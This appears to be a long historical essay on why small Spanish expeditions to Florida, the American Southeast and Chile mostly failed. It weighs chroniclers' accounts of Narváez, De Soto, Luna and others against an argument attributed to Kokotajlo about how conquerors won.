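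*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, says that arguments about selection also often go wrong because the two sides misunderstand which outcome they are discussing. This could easily happen with the entradas. An expedition might overthrow a ruler, hold a province, found a lasting town or make its investors rich, and a commander who managed one of these often failed at the others. A success rate is therefore meaningful only once someone has chosen which of these outcomes counts as success.

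Even if many failures are missing, the two victories count heavily against very low success rates. If small expeditions succeeded only 1 per cent of the time, twenty attempts would produce two or more successes less than 2 per cent of the time. At a success rate of 20 per cent, they would do so 93 per cent of the time. The evidence therefore favours 20 per cent over 1 per cent by about 55 to 1, although it can hardly distinguish 20 per cent from 80. This is a problem for the view that a small force has practically no chance against a large society, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of attempts. With two hundred attempts, a success rate of 1 per cent would produce two or more conquests about 60 per cent of the time, so Cortés and Pizarro would be only weak evidence against it.

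## Florida from Ponce de León to Luna

Sixteenth-century Spaniards used the name Florida for a large, loosely defined region that ran along the Gulf of Mexico from the present state of Florida towards Mexico, and up the Atlantic coast at least as far as the Carolinas. Between 1521 and 1561 five armed expeditions tried to conquer or settle part of it, and all failed. Hernando de Soto led the one that went furthest inland. Juan Ponce de León, Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, Pánfilo de Narváez and Tristán de Luna led the other four. Narváez's is by far the best recorded of those four, because an officer who survived it wrote a book about it.

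### Narváez reaches the wrong coast

Narváez, the commander Cortés had beaten in 1520, obtained a capitulación in December 1526 for the Gulf coast between the Río de las Palmas, now in north-eastern Mexico, and the cape of Florida. His treasurer and second in command was Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, a veteran of the Italian wars, who published his account in 1542. An English version appeared as *Account of Cabeza de Vaca* (1905).

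Five ships left Spain with about 600 people on 17 June 1527, according to Texas State University's translation, *La Relación*. (The 1905 translation gives 27 June.) More than 140 men deserted at Santo Domingo, where the colonists made them better offers. They may also have heard about Ayllón's colony, whose survivors had returned to the Caribbean some months earlier. In Cuba, Narváez sent two ships to the port of Trinidad for supplies, and a hurricane sank both, killing 60 people and 20 horses. Cabeza de Vaca lived because he had gone ashore. The others were so frightened that they begged to spend the winter in Cuba.

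Narváez found more recruits and sailed again in February 1528 with 400 men and 80 horses. He had hired a pilot named Miruelo, who said he had been to the Río de las Palmas and knew the whole northern coast. Miruelo ran the fleet onto a shoal off Cuba, where it stuck for fifteen days. Gales then kept it out of Havana, where another ship was waiting with forty men, and blew it across to the west coast of Florida. The expedition landed near Tampa Bay in April with 42 horses still alive, most too thin to be of much use.

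The pilots did not know where they were. They thought Pánuco, a Spanish settlement on the Mexican coast, was ten or fifteen leagues (about 30 to 45 miles) away, but it was across the Gulf, more than a thousand miles off by land. Narváez even ordered one of his ships to sail "towards Florida" in search of a harbour.

His information about the country was also poor. In a village near the bay the Spaniards found some merchants' boxes from Castile, each with a corpse in it, along with linen, feather headdresses and a little gold. These things had probably come from a Spanish wreck. The expedition had no interpreter, so the men asked by signs where the gold came from. The villagers directed them to a distant province called Apalachee and indicated that it had plenty of gold and everything else the Spaniards valued, which also gave the Spaniards a reason to leave.

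### The decision to leave the ships

On 1 May Narváez called his officers together and proposed to march inland while the ships followed the coast to a harbour the pilots believed was near. Cabeza de Vaca objected that the pilots were lost and disagreed with one another, that nobody could talk to the inhabitants, and that each man would have only about a pound of biscuit and a pound of bacon. He wanted everyone to re-embark and look for a better place. The senior friar replied that they could not miss the harbour if they kept to the coast, and that going back to sea after so many storms would be tempting God. Only the notary wanted the ships safe in a known port first. Narváez offered Cabeza de Vaca command of the ships, suggesting that he was afraid to march, but Cabeza de Vaca refused because he would rather risk his life than his good name.

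He learned years later what had happened to the ships and described it in his last chapter, which Cyclone Covey translated in *Adventures in the Unknown Interior of America* (1961). The nearly one hundred people who had stayed aboard sailed up the coast, found no harbour, turned back, and discovered an excellent one five leagues (about 15 miles) below the landing place. Covey identifies it as Tampa Bay. The ship from Havana joined them there, and they searched for Narváez for almost a year before giving up and sailing to Mexico. Narváez could have had a supply base at this harbour, only a few days' sail from Havana, but he was marching away from it.

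The decision looks idiotic, and Covey calls Narváez a "grasping bungler". Yet Cortés put his ships out of action before marching inland in 1519, and people have admired his nerve ever since. Denrell described this problem with hindsight, although Cortés did have better reasons for confidence, since he knew where he was, had interpreters, and left a garrison on the coast.

### The march to Apalachee

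Narváez set out with 300 men, forty of them mounted. Each man carried two pounds of biscuit and half a pound of bacon. For fifteen days they saw no house and no other person, and found nothing to eat but palmetto. Then they came to a river, seized several people on the far bank, and lived for a few days on the maize in their captives' village. Cabeza de Vaca twice asked for a search for the sea, but the search parties found only a shallow bay that no ship could enter.

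In mid-June Narváez had a chance to gain an ally. A chief named Dulchanchellin came to meet him, riding on another man's shoulders behind a band of flute players, and gave him the painted deerskin he was wearing. The Spaniards understood from his gestures that he was an enemy of the Apalachee and would help to fight them. Cortés had won Mexico with allies of this kind. Dulchanchellin's people helped the Spaniards across a dangerous river and sent them maize, but that night someone shot an arrow at a Spaniard who had gone for water, and by morning the whole village had fled. Narváez then ambushed some people who were following his column and took three or four of them as guides. Cabeza de Vaca does not explain what went wrong, and he may never have known, since neither side understood the other's language.

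Narváez and his men reached Apalachee on 25 June and found forty small thatched houses, plenty of ripe maize and no gold. The men of the village came back two hours later and peacefully asked for their women and children. Narváez released them but kept a chief. Seizing the ruler was the standard Spanish plan, and it paralysed the Inca empire at Cajamarca four years later, but in Apalachee it started a war. The next day the villagers set fire to the houses where the Spaniards were sleeping, and the day after that men from another village attacked. Whoever the chief was, holding him did not give Narváez control over the archers in the woods.

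The Spaniards stayed 25 days, during which archers shot at men and horses whenever they went for water. The town was probably only an outlying village, but the captives told Narváez that it was the largest in the country and that the people further inland were poorer. He therefore turned south towards Aute, a village near the sea that was supposed to have plenty of food.

On the way there, the Spaniards' horses and armour were of little use against the Apalachee in a swamp. The Apalachee attacked when the column was chest-deep in water among fallen trees, where the horses could not charge, and Narváez had to order his horsemen to dismount. Arrows wounded men in good armour, and one killed a man by passing over the edge of his breastplate and through his neck. When the Spaniards reached open ground, they charged twice and killed two of their attackers, but the rest disappeared into the forest.

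The fighting killed few people, however. Cabeza de Vaca describes twelve combat deaths on the Spanish side between Apalachee and the coast, including that of a Mexican nobleman called Don Pedro, and four on the other side. Ten of the twelve died while gathering shellfish within sight of the camp. More than forty others died of sickness and hunger. The archers probably contributed to those deaths too, by making it dangerous to look for food or water.

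### The boats

The people of Aute had burned their houses and gone, leaving their crops in the fields. A third of the Spaniards were dangerously ill by the time they reached the coast, and most of the horsemen began to slip away until their comrades shamed them into staying. Nobody knew where the ships were. The men decided to build boats though they had only one carpenter and no tools.

Narváez's men made a bellows from deerskin and turned their stirrups, spurs and crossbows into nails, saws and axes. They used palmetto fibre and pine pitch to seal the hulls, horsehair for rope and their own shirts for sails. They killed a horse every third day to feed the workers and the sick, and raided Aute four times for maize. Building the boats took from 4 August to 20 September. By then they had used up most of the weapons and horses that were supposed to give them their advantage.

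On 22 September, 242 men put to sea in five boats, so heavily loaded that the sides stood half a foot above the water. More than four fifths of the men who had left the ships in May were still alive after nearly five months in hostile country, but almost all of them died in the following months.

None of them knew how to navigate. They followed the coast west for weeks, and their water bags, made from the skin of horses' legs, rotted. Five men died after drinking seawater. At one village a chief gave them fish and water, but after dark his people attacked them and hit Narváez in the face with a stone. Further on, the current of a river, almost certainly the Mississippi, carried the boats out to sea and scattered them. Narváez's boat had the strongest rowers. Cabeza de Vaca asked him for a rope, and then for orders. Narváez answered that it was no time for orders and that each man should save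 himself, and rowed away.

### Texas

In early November two of the boats, with about eighty men, came ashore on or near Galveston Island, Texas. Cabeza de Vaca's crew tried to put to sea again, but the surf overturned their boat. Three men drowned and the rest lost their clothes. When the islanders saw what had happened, they sat down and wept with the survivors for half an hour. Some of the Spaniards had been in Mexico and warned that the islanders would surely sacrifice anyone who went home with them. The survivors went, and the islanders lit fires along the path so that nobody would freeze. They fed the Spaniards when they arrived.

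Food soon ran out for everyone. Five Spaniards living apart on the shore ate one another until only one was left, which horrified the islanders. Only fifteen of the eighty Spaniards lived through the winter. A stomach illness then killed about half of the islanders. Disease had helped the invaders in Mexico, but here some of the islanders blamed the surviving Spaniards for it and proposed to kill them. The Spaniards were spared after one man objected that people with such powers would have saved their own friends.

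The men from Narváez's boat and one other landed further along the coast. Narváez stayed aboard one night with a sick page and a pilot, and a north wind blew them out to sea. The men on shore starved, and the last of them, Hernando de Esquivel, survived by eating the dead. Another Spaniard later found him and urged him to escape to Pánuco, but Esquivel refused because the friars had told him that they had already passed it. This was the pilots' mistake about where they had landed, or one very like it, and it was still leading to deaths on the coast of Texas.

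Cabeza de Vaca spent nearly six years on this coast, first as a forced labourer and then as a pedlar of shells and hides. He escaped with Andrés Dorantes, Alonso del Castillo and Estevanico, an African whom Dorantes held as a slave. They crossed the continent with a reputation as healers and in 1536 met a party of Spanish slave hunters in north-western Mexico.

These four were the only known survivors of the 300 who marched inland, not of the 600 who left Spain, as writers often claim. The deserters had stayed in Santo Domingo, and many of the people on the ships lived. In *Texts and Miracles in the New and Old Worlds*, Robert Goodwin names several, whom he traced through petitions in the archives at Seville. Some of them later joined the conquest of western Mexico, and another went to what is now Colombia. Local people captured Juan Ortiz, a sailor, when he went ashore to pick up what looked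 like a letter from Narváez. He lived among them until De Soto's men found him in 1539.

### How far to trust Cabeza de Vaca

Cabeza de Vaca's story of the quarrel over the ships makes him look good. He gives the right advice, demands that a notary record it, and then marches anyway for his honour. Narváez, the notary and the other officers at that meeting all died, so they could not contradict him. When he got home he wanted the next command in Florida, so he had good reason to blame the disaster on Narváez rather than on the country. The command would hardly have been worth seeking if Florida would ruin any commander.

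The book also went through many hands and retellings. Goodwin shows that the survivors told their story together in Mexico in 1536, and that the next year the Crown ordered officials to take written testimony from Cabeza de Vaca about the land and its peoples. Goodwin thinks this was probably because De Soto was preparing his own expedition. The printed version includes miracles, such as raising a man from the dead, and a Moorish woman's prophecy that the march would end in disaster. Castillo's 1547 petition to the Crown was mostly about his sufferings and left out the miracles. The royal chronicler Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo worked from a joint report by the three Spaniards, which he thought "better and clearer" than the book Cabeza de Vaca had published alone.

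Texas Beyond History's *The Survivors and Their Accounts* adds that some of the descriptions of hunger and cold may be figurative, as when a camper says he nearly froze to death. The four men did survive for years on this diet. Cabeza de Vaca admits that fear made a hundred archers on the Texas beach look like giants to the Spaniards.

His dates and distances also need checking. He writes that the fleet sighted Florida on Tuesday 12 April 1528 and anchored on Holy Thursday, but 12 April was Easter Sunday that year. The pilots swore that the march from the landing place to the boats had covered 280 leagues, nearly 870 miles by Covey's reckoning, although the two bays are less than 200 miles apart in a straight line.

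The book's numbers of people, such as the 242 men in the boats, are probably more reliable than its speeches on 1 May. Dorantes and Castillo were alive when it appeared, as were many people from the ships, so a large lie about who sailed and who died would have been risky.

### Ponce de León, Ayllón and Luna

Much less is known about Ponce de León's expedition, which Kokotajlo's reader andkat had raised as an example, but of the four it most clearly lost a fight. A former governor of Puerto Rico, he had landed in Florida in 1513. In 1521 he returned to the south-west coast to found a colony, by the usual account with two ships, about 200 people and 50 horses. Local warriors, probably Calusa, attacked the settlers soon after they landed and hit him with an arrow. The expedition withdrew to Cuba, where he died of the wound. The number of other dead is uncertain, and archaeologists have not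 found the site. The Florida Museum of Natural History describes the Calusa as the region's most powerful people, with a capital on an island in Estero Bay, where the Spaniards did not build a fort until 1566.

Ayllón, a royal official in Santo Domingo, prepared more carefully than Narváez would. In 1521 slave raiders brought back a young man from the coast of South Carolina, whom the Spaniards called Francisco de Chicora. Ayllón became his owner, listened to his stories of a rich homeland, and took him to Spain, where Ayllón obtained a contract to settle it. In 1525 he sent two ships to explore the coast. He sailed the next year with six ships and about 600 people, including women, children, priests and enslaved Africans. He also brought Francisco and other interpreters, who had gained a passage home by telling the Spaniards what they wanted to hear. They ran away at the first landing, according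 to the South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Spanish*.

The colonists lost their flagship and much of their food at about the same time. They moved south and founded a town, San Miguel de Gualdape, at the end of September 1526. Paar (2016), in *HISTORY*, describes its rapid collapse. The settlers sickened, and Ayllón died within weeks. Some of the Spaniards mutinied and locked up the town's officials, and the Africans set fire to the house of the mutineers' leader. When hungry colonists tried to steal food from the local people, the local people killed some of them. The survivors left by the middle of November. Only 150 of the 600 lived.

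Archaeologists have added little to this so far. James Spirek, South Carolina's state underwater archaeologist, has searched about 12 square miles of coast for the flagship by towing a magnetometer, which detects buried iron. No one had found the wreck or the town by June 2026, when South Carolina's Hammock Coast announced a lecture on the search. Historians still disagree about whether the town was in South Carolina or Georgia.

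Luna's expedition was the largest of the four, and the Crown backed it. In 1559 he sailed from Veracruz to Pensacola Bay with about 1,500 soldiers and colonists. On 19 September, five weeks after they arrived, a hurricane sank seven of his ships, as the University of West Florida's *Archaeologists Gather to Discuss Luna Settlement, Wrecks* recounts. The storm also destroyed most of the colony's supplies, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Spanish Exploration*. The colonists went inland to the town of Nanipacana to look for food and used up what they found there. In April 1560 Luna sent 140 soldiers and two friars north to Coosa, a powerful chiefdom that De Soto had visited twenty years earlier.

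The Spaniards spent several months at Coosa, and some of them joined its chief in a raid on a rebellious province near present-day Chattanooga. This was the closest any of the four expeditions came to the alliances Cortés made. But the chief was the overlord, and he used the raid to regain control of his own subjects. He had no reason to help the Spaniards take over. The colony failed in 1561, and the colonists returned to Mexico. The death toll is uncertain, but the colony probably lost a much smaller share of its people than Ayllón's did.

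State archaeologists found the first of Luna's wrecks in 1992, and in 2015 a chance discovery of Spanish pottery in a Pensacola neighbourhood led archaeologists to the settlement. At 13 to 15 hectares, it is the largest Spanish site of its period in the Southeast. In *The Luna Settlement*, Worth (2025) reports military gear, household pottery, traces of wooden buildings and food remains. These finds support the written accounts of a large, well-equipped colony, so a shortage of men or weapons is a poor explanation for its failure.

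### What Spanish advantages were worth in Florida

The four commanders took about 2,900 people between them, counting the 600 with whom Narváez left Spain. Luna alone had three times as many as Cortés had when he landed in Mexico, although many of Luna's were settlers. The expeditions had steel, and at least Ponce de León and Narváez brought horses, but they struggled to get enough food. Cortés and Pizarro marched through countries whose farmers already supported large cities and armies. In Florida, a few hundred newcomers could empty a village's stores in weeks and then had to find another. Ships could have brought food, but Ayllón's flagship sank with much of his, a hurricane destroyed most of Luna's fleet, and Narváez marched away from his ships.

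Steel and horses still helped the Spanish in the open, where the Apalachee usually ran from a charge. But the Apalachee could choose when to fight, and they fought in swamps, in woods and at watering places. Narváez held one of their villages for 25 days without forcing them into a decisive battle.

These failures fit poorly with Kokotajlo's idea that the conquerors won through experience. Narváez had helped to conquer Cuba and had seen Cortés's methods when Cortés defeated him. Ayllón had scouted the coast and brought interpreters. Several of Luna's officers had marched with De Soto and went back along his route to Coosa. Experience elsewhere sometimes misled them, as when Narváez held the chief at Apalachee captive, or when the men who knew Mexico expected the Texas islanders to sacrifice them. Spain did not have a lasting town in Florida until Pedro Menéndez de Avilés founded St Augustine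 in 1565, forty-four years after Ponce de León's attempt.

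## De Soto in the American Southeast

Hernando de Soto avoided most of the mistakes that had ruined Narváez. Before sailing from Cuba, he sent ships ahead to find a harbour. He left about 100 men to guard it and drove a herd of pigs inland as a reserve of food. Within days of landing he also had an interpreter, Juan Ortiz, the sailor whom local people had captured during the search for Narváez. De Soto could afford to prepare well because he had brought home more than 100,000 gold pesos after riding with Pizarro in Peru. His army spent four years in the Southeast and won most of its open battles, but it conquered nothing, and De Soto died beside the Mississippi.

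### The witnesses

The main accounts of the expedition come from three men who marched with de Soto. Luis Fernández de Biedma, the royal factor, who looked after the king's property, gave the king's council a short report in 1544. A Portuguese knight known only as the Gentleman of Elvas published a much fuller account in 1557. De Soto's secretary, Rodrigo Ranjel, kept a diary that is now lost, but the chronicler Oviedo rewrote it for his history. English versions went online in 2003 as *Relation of the Conquest of Florida* (Biedma), *True Relation of the Vicissitudes* (Elvas) and *Narrative of de Soto's Expedition* (Oviedo and Ranjel).

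Each account has weaknesses. Biedma's is brief. Elvas gives the chiefs long, courtly speeches that no interpreter could have carried across several languages. Oviedo, who knew De Soto and despised him, interrupts Ranjel's story with sermons, and his version breaks off in November 1541. Some scholars think the Elvas text borrows from Oviedo's, so a figure is more reliable when Biedma supports it than when only the other two agree.

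The fourth account, by Garcilaso de la Vega, is the best known and the least reliable. Garcilaso never went to Florida, and he wrote decades after the expedition, largely from the memories of an old soldier named Gonzalo Silvestre. In his book, published in 1605, Silvestre appears almost as often as the commanders do, but Elvas never mentions him. Historians have found towns and events in the wrong order, and some read the book as literature.

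### Hostages and porters

The army landed near Tampa Bay at the end of May 1539. Biedma counted 620 men and 223 horses. Ranjel gives 570 men, not counting the sailors, and says that 19 or 20 of the 243 horses died at sea, which leaves 223 or 224, in line with Biedma's count. Cortés had landed in Mexico with 13 horses.

Recruiting had been easy, partly because of Cabeza de Vaca. According to Elvas, Cabeza de Vaca described Florida's poverty in writing but told his relatives that he had sworn to keep certain things secret, and advised them to sell their estates and go. So many people sold their property to join that the ships could not hold them all. Once ashore, De Soto deceived the men to keep them hopeful. He ordered an officer, Baltasar de Gallegos, to send back good news from the interior whatever he found there. Gallegos wrote two letters each time, a true one and a cleverly ambiguous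 one, and De Soto showed the men only the second. They were soon begging to march inland.

Oviedo later asked one of De Soto's officers why the army behaved as it did. The officer answered that the army seized porters to carry its supplies, and had to keep seizing more because they died, escaped or wore out. He said the men took women as servants and for sex, and held chiefs so that the chiefs' subjects would stay quiet while the Spaniards looked for food. They did not settle anywhere, he said, because De Soto had not found a country rich enough to satisfy him.

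Capturing the ruler had worked in Mexico and Peru, but in the Southeast De Soto had to capture a new chief every week or two. A captive chief's people usually supplied guides and porters as far as the border of his territory. De Soto then let him go and looked for the next chief.

The chiefdoms responded very differently. At Napituca, in northern Florida, several hundred warriors tried to rescue a captive chief by inviting De Soto to a meeting on a plain. He saw the trap and hid his cavalry nearby. The horsemen broke the attack and took about 300 prisoners. One of the prisoners, a chief, hit De Soto in the mouth so hard that he spat blood. The Apalachee, who had fought Narváez, harassed the army throughout the winter of 1539–40. They twice set fire to its quarters, and two of them once charged eight horsemen.

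In what is now Georgia, by contrast, most chiefs gave the Spaniards food and porters, if only to get them to leave. The people of Ocute and its neighbour Cofaqui provided 800 porters, by Biedma's count, and offered more help if the Spaniards meant to attack their enemy, the ruler of Cofitachequi. The army got lost on the way there and lived on a pound of pork per man per day. At Cofitachequi, in present-day South Carolina, a young woman who ruled the town gave De Soto her own string of pearls. The Spaniards took about 200 pounds of pearls from the tombs, where they also found axes and rosary beads from Ayllón's lost colony. De Soto then took the woman with him as a hostage, but she escaped in the mountains.

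At Chiaha, in Tennessee, the townspeople swam and played games with the soldiers for two weeks, but ran away when De Soto demanded women. The chief of Coosa, carried on a litter and accompanied by flute players, came out to welcome him. De Soto detained the chief, and when the chief's people fled, soldiers hunted them down and put them in chains.

### Mabila

In October 1540 the army reached the town of a powerful chief in central Alabama named Tascaluça, whom the Spaniards thought a giant. They made their horses leap about in front of him, but he hardly looked up. De Soto forced him to stay the night in the Spanish quarters and asked for porters and 100 women. Tascaluça gave him 400 porters and promised to provide the women at Mabila, a town belonging to one of his vassals. He also sent messengers ahead, supposedly to have food ready.

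On 18 October De Soto reached Mabila with only a small advance guard, because the rest of his men had stopped to plunder villages along the road. A scout told him that people were carrying weapons into the town and strengthening its palisade. Luis de Moscoso, who ran the camp, wanted to stop in the woods, but Elvas records that De Soto was tired of sleeping outdoors and went in. The hosts sang and danced. Biedma saw three or four hundred people and believed afterwards that 5,000 had been in the town, most of them hiding in the houses. Tascaluça walked into one of the houses and refused to come out. A Spaniard slashed a man who had ignored an order, and archers began shooting from all sides.

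De Soto escaped with more than twenty arrows stuck in his quilted coat. Meanwhile, the porters had put the baggage down beside the palisade. The townspeople took it inside along with the porters, whom they unchained and armed with bows. The Spaniards had lost their labour force, their clothes and some of their weapons to the enemy.

The Spaniards fought very well once they were outside the town. Their horsemen pretended to flee, drew the defenders away from the wall, then turned and speared many of them. When the other soldiers arrived, De Soto surrounded the town and sent in four parties in armour with axes and torches. The defenders, including women and small boys, repeatedly drove them out. By nightfall the town had burned down. According to Biedma, the last warrior hanged himself from a tree in the palisade with his own bowstring.

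Biedma put the Spanish dead at more than 20, Elvas at 18 and Ranjel at 22. Another contemporary, Sebastián de Cañete, gave 25, but Garcilaso gave 82. Some modern accounts quote Elvas as giving 200, but the English text of his book has "eighteen".

Part of the difference might come from men who died of their wounds later. One modern estimate puts these at 48 or more, but Elvas and Biedma both write that the wounded recovered. Elvas and Ranjel agree that 102 Spaniards had died, from all causes, between the landing and the army's departure from Mabila four weeks after the battle. Ranjel describes roughly twenty deaths before Mabila and adds that the Apalachee killed many more. If 82 had died at Mabila, they and the roughly twenty would already make up the total, without the others killed by the Apalachee. About twenty killed on the day is the safest figure.

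Estimates of the native dead are much rougher. Elvas put them at about 2,500 and Ranjel at 3,000, and Biedma thought that almost nobody in the town survived. Fire had destroyed many of the bodies, and the exhausted Spaniards were unlikely to count the rest carefully. But even if the true number was only a third of Elvas's estimate, the defenders lost about forty people for each Spaniard killed.

The victory nevertheless ruined the expedition. The fire destroyed the pearls, the medicine and nearly all the clothing, and the men dressed their wounds with fat from the dead. Supply ships under Francisco Maldonado were waiting on the Gulf coast, six days away by Elvas's reckoning, but De Soto turned north and gave up his best chance of replacing what he had lost. According to Elvas, he made Ortiz keep the ships secret because he feared that, without pearls or gold to send home, nobody would come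 to Florida again. Biedma writes that the men knew about the ships and wanted to go to them, but that De Soto thought it too late in the year and needed to find food for the winter. He may have had both motives.

In late 2021 archaeologists reported Spanish objects from several native settlements in Marengo County, Alabama. They concluded that they had found the province of Mabila and that the town probably lay within a few miles, but nobody has yet announced finding the town itself. Researchers had argued about the location for centuries, and they still dispute De Soto's route after Mabila. Two other stops are better established. In 1987 the archaeologist Calvin Jones found the army's first winter camp about a mile from the Florida state capitol in Tallahassee, and many archaeologists identify a site at Parkin, Arkansas, as the town of Casqui.

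### Chicaza

The army spent its second winter at Chicaza, a town of twenty houses in northern Mississippi. By then Antonio Osorio, a nobleman who had given up a church income of 2,000 ducats a year to join, was going barefoot in the frost and digging for food with his fingernails. The chief of Chicaza often visited with presents of rabbits and skins. He also asked for help against a rebellious vassal. Elvas thought this was a trick to divide the army, and it failed because both halves stayed alert. Relations grew worse when local men began stealing the Spaniards' pigs. De Soto had two of the thieves shot, and he had a third man's hands cut off before sending him back to the chief.

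In early March 1541 de Soto demanded 200 porters from the chief. That evening he noticed that the chief's men looked hostile. In Ranjel's account he announced that this was "an Indian night" and that he would sleep armed and with his horse saddled, but he then undressed and went to bed. Moscoso put the three worst horsemen in the army on the last watch.

Before dawn about 300 warriors slipped past the sentries in twos and fours, carrying fire in small pots, and set the town alight. The Spaniards ran out half blind and without their weapons. De Soto mounted and speared one man, but nobody had tightened his saddle girth, so the saddle came off and he fell with it. According to Elvas, that man was the only attacker who died. The Spaniards lost between 11 and 14 people, more than fifty horses and several hundred pigs.

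Frightened horses probably saved the rest. They had broken loose and were galloping about in the dark, and the attackers mistook them for a cavalry charge and withdrew. According to all three accounts, the army could not have survived if the warriors had followed up the attack. Biedma adds that they meant to return the next night but that rain deterred them.

The survivors built a forge with bearskin bellows, rehardened their burnt swords, and made new saddles and lances from ash wood. When the warriors came back on 15 March, the Spaniards beat them easily on open ground. The army had recovered its fighting strength in about a week, but it could not replace the horses it had lost.

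### The canoes of Quigualtam

De Soto reached the Mississippi in May and spent about a month building barges, while warriors in some 200 canoes shot at his men. On the far side he met Casqui and Pacaha, two chiefs at war with each other. Casqui's men followed the Spaniards into Pacaha's town and helped loot it. De Soto then agreed to help Pacaha attack Casqui, but changed his mind after Casqui appealed to him. He brought the two chiefs together for dinner, where they quarrelled over who should sit on his right. He accepted women from both and left a few weeks later.

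The army wandered through Arkansas and wintered there. Ortiz died that winter, and his replacement as interpreter, a boy from Cofitachequi, spoke so little Spanish that a question that once took four words could now take a whole day. In March 1542 De Soto had about 300 fit men and 40 horses, many of them lame. He went back to the Mississippi to look for the sea, but a mounted patrol covered only about 45 miles of swamp in eight days and found no way through.

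Quigualtam, the greatest ruler in that region, lived downstream. De Soto sent word that he was the child of the Sun and expected obedience. Quigualtam answered that he would believe it if the Sun dried up the river, and that "neither for you, nor for any man, will I set back one foot". The wording is probably Elvas's own, since the boy from Cofitachequi had to interpret the message. De Soto was too ill to respond, but he ordered an attack on the town of Nilco to frighten the neighbours, and his men killed about a hundred people there. De Soto died in May.

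Moscoso took command and tried to reach Mexico by land. The army turned back somewhere in Texas after reaching people who grew no maize and so had no stores to seize. The men spent the next winter building seven boats beside the river and lived on maize taken from the town of Aminoya, whose people starved. On 2 July 1543, 322 Spaniards set off downstream. They took about 100 captives and abandoned some 500 others, including children who had learned Spanish.

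Quigualtam's fleet met the Spaniards a few days later. Elvas saw a hundred canoes with 60 or 70 men in each, while Biedma saw 40 or 50 canoes, some with as many as 80 men. The Spaniards had no working guns and at most a few broken crossbows. Juan de Guzmán took 25 men in armour to chase the canoes away. Quigualtam's men surrounded his party and overturned its boats, and most of the dead sank under the weight of their armour. For the rest of that day and that night, the archers stayed just out of reach and shot at the boats while the Spaniards hid behind their sleeping mats. Quigualtam's men turned back at the edge of his territory, and the next people took over the pursuit. Moscoso landed and slaughtered most of the remaining horses because the canoes carrying them slowed the Spanish fleet.

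The boats reached the Gulf in a little under three weeks and the Spanish settlement at Pánuco in September.

| | Elvas | Ranjel | Biedma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who landed | 600 | 570, besides sailors | 620 |
| Horses landed | 213 | about 223 | 223 |
| Spaniards killed at Mabila | 18 | 22 | more than 20 |
| Spaniards wounded at Mabila | 150 | 148 | 250 |
| Horses killed at Mabila | 12 | 7 | not given |
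| Spaniards killed at Chicaza | 11 | 12 | 13 or 14 |
| Horses lost at Chicaza | 50 | 59 | 57 |
| Spaniards killed in Guzmán's party | 11 | account ends earlier | 12 |
| Survivors at Pánuco | 311 | account ends earlier | not given |

Only Elvas gives the number of survivors, 311, which equals the 322 who embarked minus the 11 who died with Guzmán. He may have worked it out by subtraction, which would miss anyone who died later in the voyage. American Journeys, an online collection of exploration narratives, gives 300 survivors out of 640. On either count about half the army came back, a far larger share than survived Narváez's expedition. The survivors brought back no horses, guns or treasure.

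### Why winning battles was not enough

De Soto's men usually won when they could fight on open ground or bring their whole force against a town. The two attacks that did them the most damage relative to the attackers' own losses came at night, at Chicaza, and on the water, against Guzmán's party. Horses were useless in both. But lost battles account for only a small part of the failure, and these two attacks together killed about 25 people. By the end of 1541, by Elvas's count, 250 men and 150 horses had died from sickness, cold, drowning and many small fights as well as the large ones. De Soto had cut himself off from his ships and could not replace the men and horses he lost, so even a victory left him weaker.

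De Soto also gained nothing lasting from his victories. No ruler in the Southeast could have surrendered the whole region to him. Defeating Tascaluça gave him no authority at Chicaza, about a month's march away. Several chiefs wanted an ally against their neighbours, and Cortés had used similar quarrels to build his army. But De Soto accepted the chiefs' food and warriors and then left, so no alliance lasted long enough to give him a province.

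If de Soto's aim was to find another Peru, no commander could have succeeded, because the Southeast did not have the treasure. A lasting colony was a more realistic aim, but it would have needed a harbour, regular shipments of men and horses from Cuba, and one strong ally whom the Spaniards did not rob.

Oviedo thought that De Soto should have stopped at Cofitachequi, or stayed with Casqui, and learned the country gradually. This advice is sensible, but it may underestimate how hard it was to feed an army. Biedma writes that Cofitachequi had only enough food for its own people, and the Spaniards had to leave after ten or eleven days. A force large enough to survive a battle like Mabila was too large for many towns to support. Apalachee did feed the army for five months and had a harbour nearby, but its people never stopped fighting. Coosa had plenty of maize and a friendly chief, at least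 until De Soto seized him, but was far from the sea. Luna's colonists later had both a port and Coosa's help, and still failed. A more patient commander would have had a better chance than De Soto, though probably not a good one.

The expedition may still have done lasting damage to the people it could not conquer. Europeans left no record of another visit to Quigualtam's part of the river for almost 140 years. When French explorers arrived in the 1680s, many of the chiefdoms that De Soto had seen were gone, and other peoples had moved into their land. Epidemics, years of drought and wars between neighbours all probably contributed, but nobody can say how much of this began with De Soto's army.

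## Repeated Spanish defeats in Chile

Narváez, De Soto and Luna either died in the countries they came to conquer or gave them up, but in Chile the Spaniards founded a colony in 1541 that lasted until Chilean independence. For most of its first sixty years, its governors tried to subdue the Mapuche, the indigenous people of south-central Chile. (The Spaniards called them Araucanians, and many historians of the sixteenth century call them Reche.) The Mapuche killed two of those governors, and by about 1604 they had driven the Spaniards out of nearly everything between the Biobío River and the island of Chiloé. Because the war lasted so long, Chile is a good place to see what happened to the Spanish advantage once the Mapuche had got used to it.

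### Almagro finds no second Peru

Diego de Almagro, the partner who had missed the division of Atahualpa's treasure, set out from Cuzco in 1535. He had about 500 Spaniards, 100 enslaved Africans and 10,000 to 15,000 Andean auxiliaries, which may have made his army the largest in the Americas at the time. He had good reason to expect gold, because Chile had sent some to the Inca rulers every year. On the road he met an Inca officer carrying 200,000 pesos' worth and took it. The story comes from Góngora Marmolejo's *Historia de Chile desde su descubrimiento hasta el año 1575* (2003 edition), a chronicle of the colony that the captain finished in 1575.

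Almagro crossed the Andes to spare his horses 80 leagues of desert. A snowstorm caught the column without shelter, and by Góngora Marmolejo's count more than 800 of the Andean servants died, along with many horses.

In the Aconcagua valley Almagro found a Spaniard living there, Pedro Calvo, who had lost his ears as punishment for theft in Peru and had gone south to get away from anyone who knew him. Calvo had told one of two quarrelling chiefs that Spaniards were invincible, taken command of his warriors and beaten the rival so often that people obeyed Calvo almost as a lord. If the story is true, one man gained a following by winning a local war for one side, which is what Kokotajlo thinks the great conquerors did on a larger scale.

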